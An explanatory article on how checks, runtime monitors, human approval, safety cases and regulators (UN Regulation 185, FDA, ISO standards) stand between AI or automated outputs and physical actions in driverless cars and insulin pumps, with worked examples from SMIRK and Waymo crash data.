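# Checks and human review before AI controls cars and medical devices

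## How an AI output becomes a physical action, and where it can be stopped

Automatic control means measuring something, working out a response and carrying it out without a person taking each step. Cars have had it for decades in anti-lock brakes, and many people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, wear a pump that adjusts its own dose. Some newer machines, most famously driverless taxis, contain software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing its rules, a method called machine learning. A wrong output from any of these machines can injure someone, so manufacturers, regulators and clinicians place checks between the output and the physical act. Here, a gate is a check that an output, a product or an update must pass before it can cause a physical action. An actuator is the part that acts on the world, such as a brake, a steering motor, an insulin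 pump or a radiation beam.

### From a sensor to a brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps out between parked cars in front of a driverless taxi run by the US company Waymo. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) each pick up part of the scene. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned model combines these signals over time into a set of objects with their attributes. Another learned part predicts where the other road users will go and generates a trajectory, the path the car should follow. A separate validation layer then checks that trajectory. Up to this point the output is only data that software can still discard.

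A control module turns an accepted trajectory into brake pressure. Engineers can build this module with standard control methods, machine learning or a mixture of the two, according to the National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). So even a car that people loosely call "AI-driven" may use conventional control for this last step.

How the developer divides up the software affects where a check can go. In a pure end-to-end design, one model turns raw camera images into steering commands, with no list of objects or planned path in between. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects that design as a black box. Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a Waymo vice president, Srikanth Thirumalai, saying that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems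 introduces risks. Waymo has an interest in criticizing its competitors, but a planned path can only be checked if the software produces one. Waymo also trains its own model end to end, but keeps objects and road layout as explicit intermediate outputs, partly so that the car can validate them while driving. A developer without such outputs could still limit the final steering and braking commands, though with less information available about why the car is turning.

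### From a sensor to a dose

Automated insulin delivery combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that adjusts the dose. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. The controller uses the reading and its rate of change to predict glucose levels, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the controller commonly repeats this every five minutes. The Omnipod 5, a pump made by Insulet, is a typical example. Its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) covers software that takes in glucose readings and calculates very small doses, which the connected pump then delivers.

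The controllers in commercial pumps are conventional control algorithms. They should not be called AI, although the word turns up often enough in writing about them. Galeano and colleagues sort them into three classes:

- Model predictive control, used in the Omnipod 5, Control-IQ, CamAPS FX and DBLG1, works from a mathematical forecast. The forecast draws on glucose readings, the insulin already given and the changes expected next, as the review *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* explains.
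- Proportional-integral-derivative control, used in the MiniMed 780G, responds to the present distance from the target, the accumulated past error and the speed of change.
- Fuzzy logic, used in the MD-Logic system, imitates the decisions a diabetes clinician would make.

Some systems also adapt to their wearer over time, though this is much narrower than training a large model on examples. Radiotherapy planning commonly combines learned models, which outline organs or propose a plan, with physics software that calculates the dose.

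### Four places for a gate

Before release, people judge the product as a whole. Waymo makes this judgment itself, and says it puts an improved version on the road only after its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". For insulin controllers, the regulator decides. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires clinical data that represent the intended patients, a study showing that an intended user can operate the device safely, and tests of what happens when the sensor, controller and pump lose contact. Developers may assemble such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use.

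In running software, a gate is a runtime monitor, which checks another component's outputs and can block or replace them. One example is Waymo's validation layer, which the company describes as a separate, AI-based system that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo gives no figures on how often the layer blocks a path or misses a bad one. A blocked output must also be replaced with a safer action, called the fallback. For example, when the Omnipod 5 has had no sensor data for 20 minutes, it gives the wearer no more than the preset background dose until a valid reading arrives, according to the device description republished by the consultancy Innolitics.

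A human can be a gate too, in two quite different ways that depend heavily on time.

Each later update needs a new decision about whether to release it. Insulet wanted to let Omnipod 5 users choose a glucose target of 100 mg/dL, where the lowest setting had been 110. This change, together with a revised alert, went through a new FDA clearance that took 176 days. Insulet supported it with a simulated clinical trial, which compared simulated performance at the new target with real-world performance at the old one. The algorithm is conventional, and the change is easy to describe. Retraining a driving model can change its behaviour in situations nobody had in mind, which makes this kind of review harder to design.

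### How much time there is

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so nobody could read, consider and approve a request to brake for a pedestrian in time. Some software is also too slow. Waymo uses vision-language models, which interpret images using broad knowledge learned from text, to make sense of odd scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. It finds them too slow for real-time control, so they supply hints while faster models drive. Waymo's largest models can't run on the car in real time, so it trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. Any check between the planned action and the brakes therefore has to be fast software. Even a perfect check can't shorten the car's braking distance, because a vehicle "cannot brake faster than speed, mass, road conditions, and traction allow", according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026).

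Braking has another awkward property. Blocking a brake command leaves the car moving, so there is no neutral option in which nothing happens.

Five minutes between insulin adjustments is a long time by comparison, enough for software to compare several readings, sound an alert and wait for the next value. A person could examine any one adjustment, but couldn't routinely approve all 288 in a day, many of which happen while the wearer is asleep. Instead, people tell the system about meals. Insulin delivered under the skin takes time to reach the blood, and the review *Closed-loop systems* gives this delay as the reason that pumps still need accurate doses before eating. Announcing a meal gives the system information the sensor doesn't have yet, and lets a person directly influence the dose a few times a day.

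Developers are trying to remove those moments. Current systems still rely on users announcing meals and exercise, according to *Building A Consensus Definition for Fully Closed-Loop Systems* (Isaacs, 2026), which introduces a framework for systems meant to work without these announcements. *MiniMed Vivera Data and Twiist Type 2 Clearance* (Bellini, 2026) discusses early results for one algorithm with optional announcements, from 24 adults over three phases of three weeks each. The trial is enough to show the idea is feasible, but too small to reveal much about rare overdoses. Without announcements, safety also depends more on the software checks.

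In radiotherapy, before the beam comes on, the software produces a treatment plan that specifies where the beams enter and how strong they are. No radiation reaches the patient while the plan waits for review, so a clinician can usually take minutes to check it, or send it back.

### Approving and supervising

Human approval means that a person must authorize a particular action before it happens. Under human supervision, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and is expected to step in. If the person does not respond, a treatment beam that needs a clinician's approval stays off, but a car that a driver is supervising keeps going.

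Researchers often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) look at how much the person can change, which complicates the usual ranking of approval above supervision. In one of their examples, software offers a driver a single route. They class this as "trivial monitoring" because the driver can take or ignore the route but has no influence on how the software worked it out. By that standard, a clinician who can only accept or reject a finished radiotherapy plan has little more than a veto, while one who can change the constraints and have the software recalculate is much more involved. A veto can still prevent an injury if the person notices the error.

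For cars, the standard vocabulary settles who is supposed to be watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, sets out six levels:

- Up to Level 2, a human driver watches the road. A driver assistance system, meaning one that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises and stays responsible, is Level 2.
- From Level 3 upwards the car has an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must take over when the system requests it.
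- At Levels 4 and 5 the system handles the fallback itself. Level 4 works only within its operating conditions, the roads and weather for which its makers designed it, and Level 5 has no such limits.

SAE's chart separates the levels of driving automation that need human supervision from those that don't, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The 2021 revision clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

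The levels describe the roles set by a system's design, regardless of what people do in practice. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops paying attention while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A Level 2 label is therefore not evidence that anyone is watching. The levels do not cover automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

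### Broken parts and working parts that fall short

Safety engineers use a few standard terms to describe what a gate is for. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a pump giving too much insulin. Severity is how bad the harm would be, from shakiness to a coma. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and the people who release a product have to judge whether it is tolerable. For example, a cap on insulin doses reduces the risk of a large overdose, but a sensor that reads somewhat too high can still cause excess doses that fall under the cap. A safeguard can also reduce one risk while increasing another. A car that brakes at every doubtful shape will hit fewer pedestrians but be rear-ended more often.

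The car industry has separate standards for two sources of hazard. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken wire, a memory chip that corrupts a value, or a programming error that sends the wrong command. ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality", covers a system that works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or is misused in a foreseeable way. If a car misses a pedestrian because its camera failed, the problem falls under ISO 26262, but if the camera, computer and code all work and the model mistakes the pedestrian for a roadside sign, it falls under ISO 21448.

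Learned components mostly fail in this latter way because of how people make them. A conventional component has a written specification, but the National Academies point out that a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, which can never cover every input. Training usually minimises the average error, so the model gains accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones. The model may also learn an accidental pattern. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on snow in the background. Conditions also change after training. For example, a medical imaging model built on a university hospital's patients makes more errors in a hospital with a different mix of patients.

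Nothing has broken in any of these cases, so a backup computer, a common remedy for faults, is less useful. If it runs the same model on the same image, it will make the same mistake. A different kind of sensor can help. Slowing the car when the model is uncertain can also help, but only if the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is reliable. Software meant to detect that the car has left its operating conditions has a similar weakness, because it often relies on learned perception too.

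Conventional algorithms can also fall short without malfunctioning. According to the review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, proportional-integral-derivative control responds only after glucose has moved away from the target. A large unannounced meal can therefore raise glucose faster than the controller can correct it, even when the controller is working as designed. Engineers can predict this limitation from the controller's equation, but with a learned model they mostly have to find such limitations by testing.

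ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole medical device, both in normal use and after a fault, so medical devices have no exact equivalent of the split between the two car standards. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and reduces the risks, and evaluates the risk that remains. IEC 62304 covers the device's software from development through testing to maintenance, and is stricter where a failure could do more harm. Insulet tested the Omnipod 5 update under IEC 62304. The FDA rule for insulin controllers applies much the same logic as ISO 14971, requiring makers to trace every hazard to a control and show that each control works in the final design.

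That rule grew out of an application for Control-IQ, a conventional controller, but it defines the device by what it does and doesn't mention how the algorithm was built. A learned controller would therefore face the same requirements, and researchers have already tested some in patients. The University of Virginia School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency Study Finds* describes a study in which 15 adults used a neural network, a common type of learned model, in place of the conventional algorithm. The network kept their glucose in range for almost the same share of time with far less computation. Pryor and colleagues later tested a much smaller network in six adults for a week. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, 99% of that network's small doses differed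 from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar.

Developers of driving software mostly lack an older algorithm to compare against. Even with such a comparison, the remaining 1% of 288 daily adjustments is about three doses a day, and the 99% figure doesn't limit how far those can stray. A fixed limit on the dose would limit this, whichever kind of algorithm had calculated it.

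## The safety case and the decision to release

A fixed dose limit deals with one kind of error. Before a product is released, someone also has to review all its hazards and safeguards together and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers of driverless cars increasingly set out the grounds for that decision in a safety case. Makers of insulin controllers assemble much of the same material, but a regulator must agree that the risk is acceptable before they can sell their products.

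### From a claim down to the evidence

*The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence (such as analyses, inspections and test results), and a rationale that explains how the evidence supports the claims. The writer of a safety case starts with one broad claim, for example that a braking system is acceptably safe on rural roads in daylight. No single test could establish that, so the writer splits it into narrower claims, and keeps splitting them until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly.

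The rationale is easy to skimp on. Suppose a test shows that a model finds 96% of pedestrians. Whether that is good enough also depends on how many chances the model has to detect each person before it is too late to brake, whether it keeps missing the same people, and how closely the test images resemble real road conditions.

### A small case for emergency braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. They also limited it to very easy operating conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

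Radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates how soon the car would hit it. If the time is under four seconds, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A runtime monitor then checks the detection. One part of the monitor, also learned, rejects images that don't resemble the training data, and another applies simple rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be in midair. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full force.

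The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Each half of that requirement has a hazard attached. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe of the two, but noted that the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking. (This reasoning would not carry over to a driverless taxi, where a missed pedestrian has no attentive driver as a backstop. Reusing a safety case in a different product means checking assumptions like this one again.)

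The developers derived numerical requirements from the hazards. The table shows four of them, with results on a set of images the developers had kept out of training. The runtime monitor's check for unfamiliar images was switched on for these results.

| Hazard | What the requirement covers | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
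| Missed pedestrian | Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| Missed pedestrian | Sequences of five images with more than one miss | At most 1% | 2.3% |
| Ghost braking | False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |

A 7% miss rate is less alarming for a brake than it sounds, because the detector has many chances to detect the same pedestrian. At 70 km/h the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The camera takes ten images a second, so the detector has up to 40 chances in that time, though the last of them come too late to stop the car. One missed image can delay detection by a tenth of a second. Several in a row reduce the distance left for braking, so there is a separate requirement for sequences.

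Borg and colleagues then linked the requirements to the data in a matrix. For example, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever they look like, so the images must include every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions. The images therefore show eight simulated figures. Three of these, including the one child, appear only in the final verification images. The team similarly linked the requirements to 38 simulated driving scenarios, 25 in which the car must brake and 13 in which it must not. Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, the method they followed calls for 34 pieces of documentation and data.

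### What a missing link looks like

Reviewers can follow such a chain in either direction to find hazards that no requirement addresses and requirements that no test checks. SMIRK's requirements, for instance, cover only upright pedestrians, so its safety case doesn't cover a person who has fallen in the road. SMIRK is a research demonstrator and states this restriction, but the same omission would be a serious gap in a car on sale.

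Some broken links are harder to spot. The third row of the table shows a result that fails its limit, yet the paper counts it as a pass. The written requirement is that in 99% of sequences the detector misses the pedestrian at most once, so no more than 1% may be worse. The paper's table of internal test results uses a limit of 3% instead. One of these numbers is presumably a mistake, which is harmless in a simulator. In a real product, the same mistake could let through a model that fails its specification, and a reviewer would catch it only by comparing two pages far apart.

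A high average can also hide poor performance in some situations. SMIRK must perform as required in every situation within its operating conditions, including when something partly hides the pedestrian. In internal tests, the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians overall but only 78% of the partly hidden ones. Images of partly hidden pedestrians made up only 778 of the 139,526 images, too few to lower the average much.

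The runtime monitor also reduced the risk of ghost braking but increased the risk of missing pedestrians. On the verification images within 80 metres, its check for unfamiliar images cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Without the check, SMIRK would have failed its limit on ghost braking, so the developers had a reason to accept the extra misses. Test results can't show that this was the right trade-off, so someone has to argue for it and someone else should be able to challenge that argument.

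The weakest part of the safety case is probably the step from simulation to the real world. The objects that SMIRK had to ignore were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and its developers concluded that simulated data especially limits the value of such negative examples. SMIRK's low rate of ghost braking is therefore good evidence of how it responds to simple shapes such as cones, but rather poor evidence of how it would respond to a deer.

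Published standards help makers notice what they have left out. UL 4600 (2020) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and lists many topics the case must address, but sets no pass mark for how well the vehicle must drive. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the AI components inside a car and extends the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to matters such as training data and the choice of model. New designs keep adding topics. For example, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers templates for cars that follow instructions from people, because a bad instruction is a hazard that earlier driving systems didn't have.

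### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting in the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, and these rules are built around the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two instruments with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

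Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected wait of roughly a month, but the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

Both instruments put four main duties on the maker of an ADS:

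- It must run a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding hazards, making safety decisions and controlling changes over the vehicle's whole life. The draft of the global regulation requires periodic independent audits of it, both internal and external, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).
- It must write a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk.
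- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulation is credible enough to rely on.
- After release it must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities, with a data recorder on board to help.

Very little of this is a test that a car passes or fails. The draft sets performance requirements, such as that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but Sidley points out that none are quantitative. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that this was deliberate. The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to minutes in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

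There are decent reasons not to rely on a single fixed test. The same rules have to cover a motorway system that hands control back to a driver and a taxi with no steering wheel, and one test course is unlikely to suit both. Developers can also train for a fixed test. Because training favours common cases, a learned model may do very well on 50 published scenarios and badly on one outside that set. An authority can learn something about unlisted scenarios by auditing how a company looks for rare cases.

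Authorities can still run their own tests to confirm the maker's claims. Under a European Commission proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor may choose test scenarios from the system description and the claims in the safety case, and may run them in simulation. This is efficient, but an assessor who uses no other sources will mostly test situations the maker has already considered.

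The rules are flexible but vague, partly because of how they were drafted. In September 2026 the United Kingdom circulated a list of mismatches within Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the list, some requirements have no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. A reviewer would look for the same kind of gaps in a maker's safety case. Japan has separately asked whether single-model, end-to-end driving systems need their own provisions, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision or to find the root cause of an accident. Official guidance on interpreting the rules is not due for possible adoption until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so authorities might receive their first applications before they have it.

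### How good is a competent and careful driver?

Under Regulation 185, an ADS should, as a general concept, be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But nobody has measured how safe a competent and careful driver is, and it isn't obvious how to do so.

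Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets the maker choose its method but requires it to explain the choice. The maker could, for example, model a reference driver and compare the car against it, or list the behaviours expected of a good driver and show that the car displays them. The guidance does not rank any approach above the others. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard by different measures, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell which car was safer.

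Britain has debated the same phrase for years. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured it as the standard and 39% opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). Some critics thought this standard was too low for machines that don't get tired. Companies replied that nobody has defined a higher one, and the government agreed with them, partly to stay aligned with the UN rules.

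The US consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) accepts the concept but wants objective criteria, so that a maker knows what it is certifying and a regulator can check. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, object to judging safety by any single net figure. In their view, a car that lowers total risk could still be unacceptable if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people or drives in a way that would count as negligent in a human. If someone insists on it, a safety case can include separate claims about each of these issues, which is an advantage over a single crash rate.

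### Who has to say yes to a car

In Europe a government authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it, and the authority can ask for more evidence or refuse. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into the same system. Driver assistance systems, including the Tesla system that the Dutch authority approved, go through type approval under other rules. Britain plans an additional authorisation process to check whether the car can drive itself safely and legally on British roads.

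Under mutual recognition, a maker needs approval from only one authority. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities would also apply to countries that receive an approval, and the United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority granting it, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Much therefore depends on that authority's competence, and the maker has some choice about which one to approach.

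In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the federal safety standards but doesn't approve cars before sale. It investigates afterwards and can order recalls. Federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley notes, so a flexible safety case fits poorly into them. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems. A company can therefore truthfully certify a driverless car without showing any federal official that the car drives well. Some states, such as California, partly fill this gap by requiring permits.

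On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had told NHTSA that the vehicles met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit query the day service began, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, to examine the process and technical data behind that certification. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), one question is how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to such a car.

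An audit query is not a finding that Tesla did anything wrong, but the regulator began to examine the paperwork only on the day the cars started carrying customers. Even if the certification is sound, it covers federal equipment and crash standards, not whether the software can drive.

The United States seems unlikely to adopt the UN rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that after a vote, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give written reasons if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't turn the text into regulation, though the text may influence what American regulators consider good evidence. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a safety case chapter among the possible topics. Comments stay open until at least July 2027.

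China has built on the UN draft by adding more detailed requirements, so a country can evidently demand a safety case and still set specific requirements for the car. China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Who has to say yes to a medical device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. For a Class II device, the maker usually files a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of device that has low or moderate risk but no equivalent on the market can go through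 the De Novo process, which creates a category that later products can join.

Automated insulin delivery has moved down this scale as experience grew. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G went through premarket approval in 2016. In 2019 FDA authorized Control-IQ through the De Novo route and placed interoperable controllers, which are designed to work with other makers' sensors and pumps, in Class II. The Omnipod 5 could then use the 510(k) route.

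Showing that a product is equivalent to an older one is a weaker test than showing that it is safe in its own right. FDA partly compensates with special controls, which are conditions that every product in the category must meet. Those for insulin controllers are in section 862.1356 of its device regulations. Besides the clinical data, user study and lost-connection tests mentioned in the previous section, the maker must specify how accurate a connected sensor must be and how a connected pump must perform, and plan how to ensure that both comply. If the controller runs on a phone, the maker must provide specifications for the phone too. FDA can require data collection after release to look for rare harms. The maker must also agree with the other companies on who will handle complaints and report injuries, which matters when a patient uses one company's sensor, another's pump and a third's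 software.

The special controls also require the tracing that SMIRK's developers did voluntarily, so the regulator has a reason to hold the product back if a link is missing.

Learned software that produces open-ended output is harder to classify. An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 ranks generative-AI devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A program that drafts a note for a doctor to correct would presumably rank low on both, and one that sets insulin doses without asking for approval would rank high on both. Devices between these extremes are difficult to rank. One that needs a clinician's click before anything happens looks dependent by design, but if busy clinicians always click, it is acting almost alone. To rank it properly, a regulator would need evidence of how people use the device as well as a description of its design.

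The EU's AI Act largely leaves cars to vehicle approval law, but it requires the Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when writing future vehicle rules. A medical device that contains AI as a safety component, or is itself AI software, counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Its maker must then meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, in addition to the existing device rules. A conventional insulin algorithm doesn't become high-risk AI just because it automates a dose.

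The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the same indirect arrangement as cars.

### Who signs inside the company

Someone in the company has to release the product, whatever a regulator does. Under ISO 26262, the release document for a car's safety-related system carries the name and signature of the person responsible. The standard also sets different levels of independence for the people who check the work. For the most dangerous functions, the assessor must be independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority over release. An employee in another department can meet this requirement, so the assessor and the developers may both work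 under a chief executive who wants to release the product.

EU device law requires most manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, who makes sure that the company checks each device properly before release. The company may not put that person at a disadvantage for doing the job well. American vehicle law prohibits anyone from issuing a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, they would have reason to know that it is false or misleading.

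None of these rules guarantees that an objection will stop a launch. A person with a protected job and a role in signing off on the release can still lose the argument.

### Arguing for an answer already reached

People who write safety cases start from the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe and then look for support. They usually work for a company that has spent years and a lot of money on the product. Critics think this encourages them to collect favourable evidence and stop looking once they have enough.

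In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard that most likely destroyed the aircraft. The official inquiry found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork.

Consumer Reports raises the same worry about cars. It warns that if the United States adopts safety cases without changing anything else, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the maker alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. It asks for an independent assessment, either by NHTSA or by outside experts who verify the system itself.

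Defenders of safety cases mostly agree, which is why UL 4600 and the UN rules both bring in outsiders. They can also argue that fixed tests are biased, since a developer can tune a product to pass them. A written argument at least sets out its assumptions so that critics can challenge them. In SMIRK's case, formal inspections by reviewers from the participating organisations led to two more requirements, on pedestrians' size and appearance. Those reviewers were not really outsiders, and the confusion between 1% and 3% still reached the published paper, where any reader can find it.

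Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial safety case closely. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes the company's approach, including how it assesses the credibility of its own case, but it doesn't let outsiders check the evidence behind a particular release. They would need the documents, the test data and enough time to do that.

An independent assessor must also be able to test a safety case's claims and withhold consent, as European approval authorities and the FDA can. The Nimrod safety case's adviser was independent but endorsed the work without having read the reports. In the United States, an outside assessor of a driverless car's safety case generally has only the access and power the maker grants, unless a state permit requires more.

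## How many miles or patients it takes to show that a system is safe

People without access to a car's safety case can still count crashes and miles. A long driving record seems to be the most direct evidence that a car is safe, and a clinical trial provides similar evidence for an insulin controller. How much either can show depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

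Suppose harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(-rn).

The probability that a system with an event rate of r per mile drives n miles without an event is e^(-rn). If that probability is 0.05, a tester who observes n event-free miles can rule out r and any higher rate with 95% confidence. Solving e^(-rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so ruling out a rate of r takes about 3/r event-free miles.

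Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, and found that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

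Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars are probably no worse than human drivers. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer takes far more driving. If they were 20% safer, they would cause about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, compared with about 55 for human drivers, and that difference is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Kalra and Paddock estimated that hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles would be needed, depending on the question, and concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

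A stricter target pushes the number up too. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) works an example with a target of 7.1 failures per billion miles, doubles the answer as a safety margin, and gets 844 million miles. It also describes a model in which the failure rate falls as developers fix problems. This is more realistic than a constant rate, but the developer then has to justify the assumed speed of improvement. (Whether old miles still count after a software update is a question for the section on later changes.)

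The formula also applies to patients. If 300 people complete a trial and none has a serious event, the trial rules out only risks above about 1%. If 100,000 people then use the device for as long as the trial lasted, up to 1,000 of them could be seriously harmed without contradicting the trial's result.

Deaths are too rare for developers to use as the measure of safety before release. Instead, they count something more common, such as injury crashes or hours of good glucose control, and argue that rare, severe harms will follow the same pattern. This assumption is often reasonable, but developers have to justify it in any safety case that relies on it.

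### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of crash rates for its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The last column applies the 3/r formula to the human rate.

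| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference | Event-free miles needed to rule out the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% lower | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% lower | 14 million |

There are now enough miles to judge the more common outcomes. The bottom row is based on very few events. The published percentages imply about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could easily have made that one crash or eight, so the true reduction might be nearer 85%, which would still be large.

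It is hard to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. This method estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be a poor basis for comparison. Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

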